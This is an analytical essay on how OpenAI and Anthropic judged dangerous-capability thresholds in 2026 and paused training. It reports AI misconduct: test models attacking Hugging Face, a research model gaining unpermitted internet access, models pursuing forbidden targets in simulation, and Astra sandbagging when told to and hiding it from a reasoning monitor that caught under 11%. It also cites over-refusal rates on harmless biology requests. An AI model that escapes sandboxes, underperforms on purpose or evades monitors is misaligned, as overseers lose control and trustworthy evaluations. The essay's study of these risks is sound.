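OpenAI's first statement about Astra, on August 7, 2026, relied on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments, and included no scores. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* noted that the finding was preliminary, and OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical. A month earlier, models that OpenAI had not rated above High had broken into Hugging Face, which must have made the company less willing to assume that a stronger model was safe.

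On September 1 OpenAI announced that Astra "meets" the Critical threshold. The evidence it had gathered by then varied a good deal in strength.

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is probably the weakest evidence of its abilities, although it looks the most impressive. The benchmark consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and gives partial credit for progress towards a full attack. Astra got every point even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. But OpenAI suspected that some of these flaws were in Astra's training data. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that.

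OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public only after Astra's knowledge cutoff, so Astra could not have memorised them. According to noze, Astra scored 39.0%, more than three times the 11.5% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This gap is more useful than Astra's drop from 100% to 39%, which does not measure how much had leaked, because the newer flaws may be harder and OpenAI appears to report only complete attacks on them. During the test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

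Turning a known flaw into an attack does not meet the Critical definition. Astra came closer in the expert-led assessments. OpenAI's specialists gave it a goal, standard research tools, and the source code of a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, then supervised it without contributing ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the specialists found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also produced a working attack on the kernel within 12 hours.

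The security company Irregular tested Astra separately. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

The Critical definition requires hardened targets and no human intervention, but in the browser test specialists had to point out that the first attack was against a weakened copy. On a strict reading, OpenAI could therefore have said only that it could not rule out Critical capability. It went further, which was less convenient but seems right, because the specialists corrected a mistake without supplying a method, and an attacker could do the same.

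The new wording made little immediate difference to the safeguards, because OpenAI had started tightening its controls in August. But it is harder to withdraw than "cannot rule out". OpenAI could have dropped the earlier wording if better tests had shown Astra failing, but a success against the official release of a hardened browser would still count even if Astra failed later tests.

### Ruling out the higher thresholds

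OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity but ruled out Critical in biology. The table gives the indicative thresholds and results from the system card. Where there are two scores, the second counts refusals as correct answers, because a model may refuse questions it could answer correctly. For three of the four Critical tests, OpenAI also tested a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and the table gives the better result.

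| Level | What the test covers | Indicative threshold | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% (63.1%) |
| High | errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% (45.4%) |
| High | unwritten laboratory know-how | 80% | 63.3% (90.0%) |
| High | errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% (63.5%) |
| Critical | whether variants of a virus's shell assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 |
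| Critical | how changes to a protein affect its function | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Critical | which viruses can enter which cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Critical | how a virus and its host evolve together | 9.40 or lower | 12.58 |

Astra exceeded the threshold on three of the four High tests, one of them only because of the refusals. OpenAI concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat the model as High, although it suspects that two of those three tests are saturated and says that laboratory studies may change the verdict. Astra was below every Critical threshold, so OpenAI concluded that the model did not need Critical safeguards.

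The rule appears to be the same at both levels, but OpenAI had better grounds for the High thresholds, which are based on human experts' scores. It calls the Critical thresholds preliminary, says most were difficult to set, and based them largely on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Some outside evidence also suggested higher capability. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that two versions of Astra were the first models it had tested to produce workable protein designs within its limits on time and computing.

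The outcome of the first Critical test depends heavily on where a company sets its threshold. Dyno Therapeutics supplied versions of the test to OpenAI and Anthropic. On OpenAI's version, a simple use of ESM-2, a freely available protein model, scores 0.288. OpenAI set its threshold at about twice that, and Astra scored below it. Anthropic sets its threshold at ESM-2's score, and every Claude model it has tested from Sonnet 4.6 onwards has exceeded it. The set-ups differ too much to compare scores directly, but Astra would have been well above the threshold if OpenAI had also set it at ESM-2's score. Anthropic treats passing its threshold as an early sign rather than a conclusive result.

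Anthropic has found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models have crossed its higher capability thresholds. In November 2025 it determined that Claude Opus 4.5 had not crossed CBRN-4, a threshold that partly concerned whether a model could raise a second-tier state weapons programme to the level of a first-tier one. The blog commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) noted with some alarm that Anthropic qualified this determination in the next sentence, which began with "However".

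Anthropic's judgement of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 was even closer. Mythos 5 has the same weights as the public version, Fable 5, but lacks certain safeguards and is for vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two describes the model without safeguards as able to "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic also thinks the model would probably make an expert team more likely to succeed in developing a novel biological weapon. Anthropic still judged that Mythos 5 was "near the border" of CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, but had not crossed it.

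The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were generalists. Two of the generalist teams beat all the specialist teams. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. With only six teams, generalists would take the top two places one time in five even if all the teams were equally good. But equal performance would still be worrying, because CB-2 concerns a model that can replace scarce specialists.

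Anthropic gave more weight to two weaknesses. Mythos 5 rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it tended to continue with plans after identifying flaws in them. In another trial, five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and every plan had critical gaps.

### Whether the standard of proof was the same

Anthropic reasoned differently about the two thresholds. For CB-1, which covers known weapons, it would classify Mythos 5 as over the threshold "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". For CB-2, it had evidence on both sides and a model near the threshold, and it settled on "not crossed". Under the CB-1 standard, it would have needed compelling evidence that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, and its own description of the judgement suggests that it lacked such evidence.

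Anthropic also treated uncertainty differently. It could not test in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work, and it listed this along with the weaknesses that counted against CB-2. Under the precautionary argument, an untested design should count as a reason for caution, because the danger has not been ruled out. The policy that applied to Opus 4 also required the next level of protection unless a model was far enough below the threshold, so a model near the threshold could hardly have avoided it.

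The cost rule doesn't justify a more relaxed standard either. If a novel weapon did ten times as much harm as a known one, M in the earlier example would be $9.5 billion and the tipping point would fall from 5% to about 0.5%. It would stay at 5% only if a false alarm also cost ten times as much. That is possible, because restricting advanced biology research is more expensive than blocking questions about known weapons, but Anthropic did not make that argument.

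The wording of CB-2 had also changed shortly before. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old text covered help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new text requires a model that can stand in for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, yet it believes that Mythos 5 would help expert teams, which sounds closer to the old wording.

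Several points support Anthropic's position. The weaknesses that testers saw in Mythos 5 were specific and kept recurring, so the company had more evidence than the model's lack of success. It also added classifiers to Fable 5 that block advanced biology research, despite the negative verdict. Since February 2026 its policy has depended more on overall risk than on whether a model crosses a particular threshold, and the company says it may analyse the threshold in less detail when it already has the protections in place.

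The verdict may have mattered most for the security of the model's weights. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 controls, while conceding that a determined and well-resourced state, the kind of actor CB-2 is about, could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights.

Anthropic also judged that two later models, Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 (released in September), had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It held its judgement of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

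*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment posted on LessWrong, agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but finds it thinly supported. The verdict relied mainly on the opinions of what may have been fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. The review also estimates that human participants in one design task had two to ten times the model's resources, so more computing might have raised the model's score. Anthropic disclosed no outside check of its chemical and biological verdict before release, although it had given outside testers a version of the model to test for other risks. SecureBio's later review of the August Risk Report partly answers this last criticism, but that report is about Anthropic's models in general, not the verdict on Mythos 5.1.

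Anthropic can avoid some of this work by comparing a new model with an earlier one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not go beyond what its most capable model could already do, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 finds it no more capable overall than Fable 5. This is reasonable, but it makes later verdicts depend on the first. If Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5, a weaker model could still be over CB-2. A model could also be weaker overall but stronger in biology.

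### Objections to treating doubt as danger

A company with a weak test cannot rule out much, so under this rule it may restrict a harmless model. This drawback falls partly on the company, which is the one able to build a better test. A rule that restricted models only when a test found a dangerous capability would reward companies for having tests too weak to find anything.

Weak tests can also make a dangerous model look safe, and this is harder to notice. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide this from a program monitoring its reasoning. The monitor caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did this without being told to. OpenAI has not reported that Astra does so, but the result weakens every verdict that depends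 on low scores, including OpenAI's verdict that Astra is below Critical in biology.

A more practical complaint is that the labels become less informative. OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent a High rating in biology in July 2025. Fourteen months later, Astra has the same rating, and so does GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in the GPT-6 family. A reader can't tell from the label which of these models OpenAI believes are dangerous and which it just can't rule out as dangerous. The Astra system card doesn't settle this, since it describes the model in one place as reaching High in biology and in another as treated that way as a precaution.

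gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk* proposes intermediate warning levels, which would help a little. It would be simpler for a company to publish its estimate of p next to the label. "High, probability 30%" would tell a biosecurity official far more than "High", even if the 30% was rough. The company would then have to defend the number, which may be why none has offered one.

Precaution also hinders legitimate work. SecureBio found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also failed to allow 4.7% of the harmless requests in the same test, compared with 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In cybersecurity, OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would also prevent some legitimate work by defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. This burden belongs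 in F and can be large. If defenders can't find flaws that attackers will soon find with another model, F also includes some of the harm that the safeguards were supposed to prevent.

Developers reply that they can give vetted users more access, and that the designation is provisional. Anthropic said that it might remove the ASL-3 protections from Opus 4 if further tests cleared the model. Neither company appears to have withdrawn a precautionary designation. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues would have been a reason to reconsider the designations of the mid-2025 models, but its results came after stronger models had replaced them. In practice, a provisional designation tends to last as long as the model does, and the next model starts with the same designation.

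The most troubling objection is that companies may be cautious only while caution is cheap. In the invented example, society should accept safeguards once p passes 5%. Suppose the company would pay the whole $50 million for a false alarm but bear only a twentieth of the harm from a miss. Its own M would be $47.5 million, and the safeguards would be worth their cost to the company only once p passed 51%. The more the safeguards cost, the more proof of danger it will want, and its staff could feel this pressure without being dishonest.

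Anthropic's verdicts fit this suspicion fairly well. The company asks for compelling evidence of safety for CB-1, where the ASL-3 classifiers block a narrow range of questions and require only moderately more computing. It accepted weaker evidence for CB-2, where restrictions would affect much more valuable work. But the verdicts also fit an honest reading of the test results, and the outside reviewers who criticised the evidence for Mythos 5.1 came to the same conclusion.

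Astra is the best evidence against the objection. OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out Critical capability, even though Astra was its next flagship model and the announcement was bound to delay it. OpenAI gave up less with the September 1 verdict, because by then it already considered the safeguards sufficient, and it released the model two days later.

A company could make the suspicion easier to test by writing down beforehand which results would show that a model is below a threshold. OpenAI does part of this with its indicative thresholds. Anthropic also set cutoffs for its automated CB-2 tests, and Mythos 5 passed several of them. But the verdict depended on what the red-teamers thought of the model's ideas and judgement, and Anthropic seems to have set no cutoff for that.

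## Judging whether a model can automate AI research or counts as AGI

Anthropic specified in advance that its models would reach its threshold for automated AI research if AI progress ran at twice its earlier rate and automation was a plausible cause. In early November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, mostly because of AI. That same week, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

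A model meets the threshold for automating AI research if it can improve AI systems with little or no help from people. It doesn't need broad skill, which means doing well in many fields, such as law, medicine and programming. A system that only improved training methods could make AI much more capable without knowing any law, while a model that was excellent at law and medicine could be bad at choosing experiments. People often treat the threshold as a test of broad skill or of artificial general intelligence (AGI), though they disagree about which abilities a model needs to count as AGI.

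Developers set thresholds for automated AI research because they can describe how it would lead to harm. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* gives the usual argument that a company with an AI as good as its best researchers could run thousands of copies to build a better AI, which would then do the next round of research even faster. OpenAI's 2023 framework warned that the resulting gains "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react". A safety team could not tell from the label "AGI" whether to guard against a virus or theft of the model's weights, and the label has mattered more as a term in contracts.

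### Whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To apply this definition, a company would have to compare the model with people in many occupations and decide whether physical work counts. A model that did excellent work but needed constant direction would not qualify.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades AI systems by comparing them with people on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. An Emerging system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. The paper put ChatGPT at this level at the time. A Competent system matches at least the median skilled adult, an Expert one the 90th percentile, and a Virtuoso one the 99th. A Superhuman system outperforms everybody. The paper rates autonomy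 separately, because people partly choose how much to hand over to a system.

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how hard it is to apply either definition. The test consists of small game-like environments without instructions, so a model has to explore each one to work out the goal. People can solve all of them. On September 3, 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard set-up, which is the same for every developer's models, and 99.9% in a set-up that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. In March, the best score by any leading model had been 0.5%.

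Neither score is nearly enough to determine whether Astra meets the charter's definition. Being able to learn unfamiliar games by trial and error would probably help in many jobs, but the test doesn't measure performance in those jobs. The scores are slightly more useful for DeepMind's scheme, which includes learning new skills. But a percentage on the test doesn't show Astra's percentile among people, and the test covers only one kind of task, so it can't show that Astra's abilities are broad.

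The 99.9% score is better for judging danger, because users may be able to run the model with similar software, and developers already include such software when they test a model's hacking ability. The 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with a rival's model, and the foundation treats it as the like-for-like result. Judging whether the model itself is generally intelligent requires first deciding whether the software that manages its memory is part of the model.

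OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated the test, while the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. These statements are compatible because a model can saturate the test without being AGI. The test can still be useful for showing which models fall short of AGI.

### AI research in the frameworks

The thresholds for AI research are easier to apply, although they differ a good deal. Some developers describe a model that could replace researchers, and others describe an acceleration in progress. The table paraphrases OpenAI's April 2025 framework, Anthropic's July 2026 policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025.

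| Threshold | Work the model can do | Acceleration in progress |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | as much help as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | not stated |
| OpenAI, Critical | a superhuman research scientist | a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Anthropic | all of the company's research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost | twice the earlier rate, with automation as a plausible cause |
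| Google DeepMind | any team at Google that works on improving AI, at about the same cost | substantially faster than historical rates |

Meeting either description is enough to reach OpenAI's Critical level or Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's thresholds, though Google DeepMind treats its two as separate levels. If AI had doubled a company's pace of progress, the company would be over Anthropic's threshold but could be far below OpenAI's Critical level, which requires progress five times as fast.

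Google DeepMind's wording leaves the most room for interpretation. It gives no number for "substantially", and "any team" could mean that the model can replace at least one team or every team. Anthropic avoids the second problem by referring to its entire research staff.

Anthropic's threshold covers other fields in which very fast progress could upset international security, including energy, robotics and weapons development. For now Anthropic tests only for AI research, partly because it is easier to assess and partly because faster AI research could soon lead to the other dangers.

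### What it takes to double progress

Anthropic counts progress as doubled if one year brings as much improvement as two years would have brought at the earlier rate. It must compare this progress both with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Automation, rather than more staff or computing, must plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

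Anthropic illustrates this with effective compute. Suppose a company normally triples both its training computation and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, so that effective compute grows ninefold. Two years of this growth in one would multiply effective compute by 81 (9 × 9). If computation still triples, the algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is normally three years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3).

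Researchers have to speed up even more than that, because they need computing to test their ideas. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, uses a simple model in which labour and computing for experiments matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing for experiments)

Without extra computing, doubling researchers' productivity raises the rate of algorithmic progress by a factor of √2, or about 1.41, and tripling that rate takes nine times the labour. In Anthropic's example, where algorithms and computing contribute equally, doubling productivity makes total progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Cotra also expects each new idea to take more work than the last, so AI has to provide ever more help just to maintain the faster pace. She guesses that doubling the current rate of progress takes roughly a tenfold increase in effective labour, with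 a wide margin either way.

### Why more code is not more progress

Companies most often quote figures that measure activity. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software. Each engineer was producing about eight times as much code, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

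One reason is that code is only part of the work. If writing code takes up a share f of a project and becomes s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Amdahl's law limits how much faster coding can speed up a whole project. If coding is 40% of the work (an invented figure) and becomes eight times as fast, the project goes about 1.5 times as fast. Even instant coding would make it only about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic has run into this limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more, people could not review the code fast enough. Some of the extra code may also have little value, since engineers will build things they would not have bothered with when coding took longer.

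In September Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, which comes closer to measuring research. It rates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude models made the ratings, which is a weakness, but that is unlikely to explain all of such a large increase.

A 26% share doesn't imply that progress has doubled. If people do the remaining 74% of the work at their old speed, the company gets through 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much work as before. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with the work that people lead, or smaller, if Claude mostly leads less important projects. Progress also doesn't rise in proportion to the amount of research work, because experiments still need computing power.

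Anthropic could therefore report the 26% and, a few days later, conclude in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that it had not reached the threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card gave the speed-up as 1.5 times or more. That range includes the threshold of two, so the card is better support for saying that the threshold had not been shown to be crossed than for saying that it had not been crossed.

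Anthropic's confidence had already been falling. Its February 2026 Risk Report relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and thought the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion, criticising the survey's small sample and framing. METR also pointed out that Anthropic had largely overlooked the possibility that AI research would speed up greatly before AI could do all of it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that, in the August report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic still rated the risk "low", but rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found noticeably less conviction behind the rating, because the company's best task-based tests had saturated.

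### OpenAI's research intern

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal Sam Altman had set publicly in October 2025. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. OpenAI's next goal is a full automated researcher by March 2028.

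OpenAI published measurements of its own research staff at the same time. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that by mid-August OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had worked fewer total hours than the people. The median researcher's agents were using more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

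These figures show that researchers find the agents useful, but an agent may achieve far less in a day than a person does. Over six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed needed at least one human intervention. That share excludes failed tasks, so agents completed well under half of all the tasks they attempted at that length without help. Very little of their output was high-level planning.

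This fits the word "intern" fairly well, since interns also need help. But OpenAI's definition suggests a system that can manage several days' work independently, and these systems usually need somebody to step in within a day. The averages may understate how independently the newest models work, because the six months include older ones.

The Preparedness Framework has no "intern" level, but the description resembles its High threshold, which refers to an assistant as good as a mid-career engineer. OpenAI might sincerely call a system an intern and deny that it matches a mid-career engineer, but it would need to explain how it tells the two apart, because of the two labels only High triggers the framework's security requirements.

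### METR's study of Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. They asked whether the company's models were improving faster, how much of any speedup AI had caused, and whether anything was likely to stop the speedup. Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and computing, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with important staff.

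The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025 that number has been rising an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This result depends heavily on the unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, whose training ended between July and October. As Mowshowitz concedes, someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress had jumped once with Claude Mythos and otherwise continued at the old rate.

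When Mythos Preview appeared in the spring, *Over eight months of progress in two* suggested that an unusually large training run might explain the jump in capability, in which case the jump could be temporary. After seeing the internal data, METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute.

The estimate of AI's contribution is less certain. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the additional 0.9, and without AI Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast. METR also thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. People were still making the most important contributions to training, with AI assisting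 them.

Staff using the best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5. In Cotra's simple model, 12 times the labour would make total progress about 2.2 times as fast, close to what METR found. But the 12-fold estimate came from informal polls and interviews, and METR had warned in its earlier review that people are bad at estimating such gains. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that a proper measurement would need a controlled experiment in which the same researchers worked with and without AI.

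METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration because the index favours tasks with answers that can be checked, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, which makes later progress look fast. Or it may have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates have risen further recently. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

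Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, defending the redactions on the grounds that publishing what drives the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". That is a serious reason, but it also means that the public is likely to see less of the evidence for a dangerous acceleration as that evidence gets stronger.

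Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. Her argument is weakest in its claim that the pace of progress has doubled. METR's central estimate is 1.9 times the earlier pace, the threshold refers to aggregate capabilities, and METR is much less sure about tasks that are hard to specify. The multiple also depends on the baseline. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year on average but by 12 in its best sustained period, a rise of 19 points in a year would be 1.9 times the average but only 1.6 times the best.

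The rest of the wording supports Cotra's position. Anthropic's policy counts a doubling that the company expects as well as one it has observed, and automation need only be a plausible cause. A company at 1.9 times, with growing help from AI and no bottleneck that it foresees, would struggle to argue that it did not expect to reach double. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks, including its position on the threshold.

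### Whether anyone would notice in time

A threshold based on the rate of progress may be crossed months before anyone can tell. Suppose an index rises by 10 points a year, and each model scores up to 3 points above or below the trend. If progress doubles, the index rises by an extra 10 points a year, so it takes about seven months for the extra gain to reach 6 points, the difference between the highest and lowest scores that normal variation could produce. In those seven months, the company makes more progress than it previously made in a year.

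Something like this seems to have happened. METR dates the change at Anthropic to October 2025. After Mythos Preview came out in the spring, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell. In August Anthropic said its research was not yet going twice as fast. METR's estimate appeared in November, more than a year after the change. But nobody knows whether, or when, progress reached double the old rate.

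OpenAI's Critical threshold has a worse version of the same problem. OpenAI calls its measure of acceleration a lagging indicator, and gives four weeks as an example of how short a model generation might become. If that pace had to continue for three months, OpenAI would have produced about three new generations of models before the indicator confirmed that the threshold had been crossed.

Tests of research ability should give earlier warning, because a developer can run them on a new model before its staff rely on it. But these tests quickly become too easy. Anthropic says that in 2024 models reproduced the results of published papers about 20% of the time on one test, CORE-Bench, and that they had saturated it fifteen months later. A sudden improvement in research ability, which Pachocki considers plausible, would leave even less time.

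Late notice matters because the protections take time to build. Anthropic's plan for models over this threshold includes ambitious security research and complete logs of all critical AI development, which it would analyse for signs of misconduct by people or models. It recommends that the whole industry have security strong enough to resist the best-resourced states that are not part of a credible safety regime.

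Anthropic can act before it is sure, as it did with biological weapons. If we read METR's interval as a rough probability distribution, there is about a 40% chance that the index is rising at least twice as fast as before. If Anthropic applied the standard it uses for known biological and chemical weapons, it would already be treating its best models as over the threshold for AI research.

Anthropic could also set an earlier threshold, which its policy mentions as a possibility. The Automation Index would be a reasonable basis for one, because it rose from under 1% to 26% in six months while the evidence on progress was still in dispute. A 10% threshold would have been reached before the August report. Anthropic would have to let somebody else check the ratings, since Claude currently makes them. It would also sometimes tighten security for an increase in automation that turned out not to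 speed up progress much, but that would be a fairly minor mistake given how long the security work takes.

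## Decisions to slow, pause or restart training

Security work takes months, and if a company trains at full speed in the meantime, its next model may need stronger protection than the company has just built. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their training for this reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers should slow the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up".

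### Why waiting for release is too late

A model in pretraining only predicts text, so it can't attack anything. In reinforcement learning, it writes and runs programs, often with tools, to earn a reward. A model that can break into well-defended systems may learn that doing so is a quick way to get the reward. This could happen even if nobody asks it to attack and nobody outside the company has access to it.

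If a company waits until release to apply its best safeguards, a model also has the least protection at this stage, while staff are still finding out how it behaves. The July attack on Hugging Face came from models in an internal test. OpenAI believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented it. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its monitoring before the attack concentrated on internal agents and frontier RL runs, and did not cover every training run that used tools.

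OpenAI's Preparedness Framework partly allowed for this. It requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, "irrespective of deployment plans", so the rule applies even if OpenAI promises to use the model only internally.

A developer may also have reason to stop when a model is below every threshold. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes how the company paused its staff's access to a model trained for very long tasks after it failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI turned those failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. This pause affected the use of a model, but OpenAI soon paused training as well.

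### OpenAI's pauses from July to October

The table separates the decisions that followed an incident from those that followed a verdict about a threshold.

| What OpenAI stopped | Trigger | What it wanted in place first | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| frontier models running code or using internet tools in research clusters | Hugging Face incident | a secure set-up for each workload | one workload at a time |
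| RL training of the latest models intended for release | mainly the same incident | hardened training environments and wider monitoring | after two weeks |
| Astra work below the new security standard | possible Critical capability, August 7 | the strictest isolation, and monitoring of all use with tools | one workload at a time |
| the largest planned RL run | both | new security requirements and more evidence of alignment | August 28 |
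| tool-using training of the most capable models | a second incident, September 20 | repairs, attack tests and no internet access | October 1 |

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns. OpenAI has explained the two-week pause in slightly different ways. In August it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and also cited Astra and rapid progress in its research. On September 1 it wrote that it had paused the training after the incident to harden its infrastructure. The later account fits what OpenAI did better, because it spent the pause on isolation and monitoring, which the incident had shown to be inadequate. Astra also can't be the reason OpenAI stopped its research workloads immediately after the incident, because OpenAI did not reach its verdict on Astra until August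 6.

The restrictions of August 7 did come from the threshold. OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out Critical capability, but it acted as though the framework's rule on development already applied. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow work on Astra until the right safeguards were ready. OpenAI required its strictest security for all work with Astra and its specialised cyber models. It also extended its monitoring from RL training and tests that used tools to everything Astra did with tools.

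On August 18, OpenAI was still holding back a significant number of Astra workloads until it could move them to more secure systems. It moved safety and alignment work first, which was sensible because researchers have to run a model to learn how it behaves. Stopping their work would have delayed the evidence OpenAI needed to end the pause.

OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer. Meanwhile, it ran smaller training jobs and tests to observe the model's behaviour, check the safeguards and collect more evidence of alignment. It restarted the large run on August 28 but kept some smaller experiments paused. Four days later it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI therefore restarted the run because it trusted its protections more, not because the model had proved less dangerous than it feared.

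A test published on September 1 shows what evidence of alignment can look like. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack and placed forbidden targets near them in a simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none.

That is a large improvement, but a low rate of misbehaviour can still cause trouble in a long training run. If the model tries to break out in one of every ten thousand attempts at a task, it would try about a hundred times in a run with a million attempts. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in ten thousand, testers would need roughly 30,000 tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble the training tasks closely. OpenAI therefore can't rely on the model's good behaviour alone and also needs secure environments.

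On September 20, a research model that OpenAI was training gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. In response to this incident, rather than to a threshold, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models with tools and said it would never resume training the model involved, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* that it resumed RL training and internal use of the frontier models on October 1, 11 days after the pause began.

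Before the restart, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found new weaknesses, which OpenAI repaired. It then reported finding no easy way for agents to get onto the internet without its monitors noticing. This does not rule out a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would notice. An honest security team might not be able to promise much more, but the restart therefore depended heavily on the monitoring.

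### What OpenAI now requires before a run

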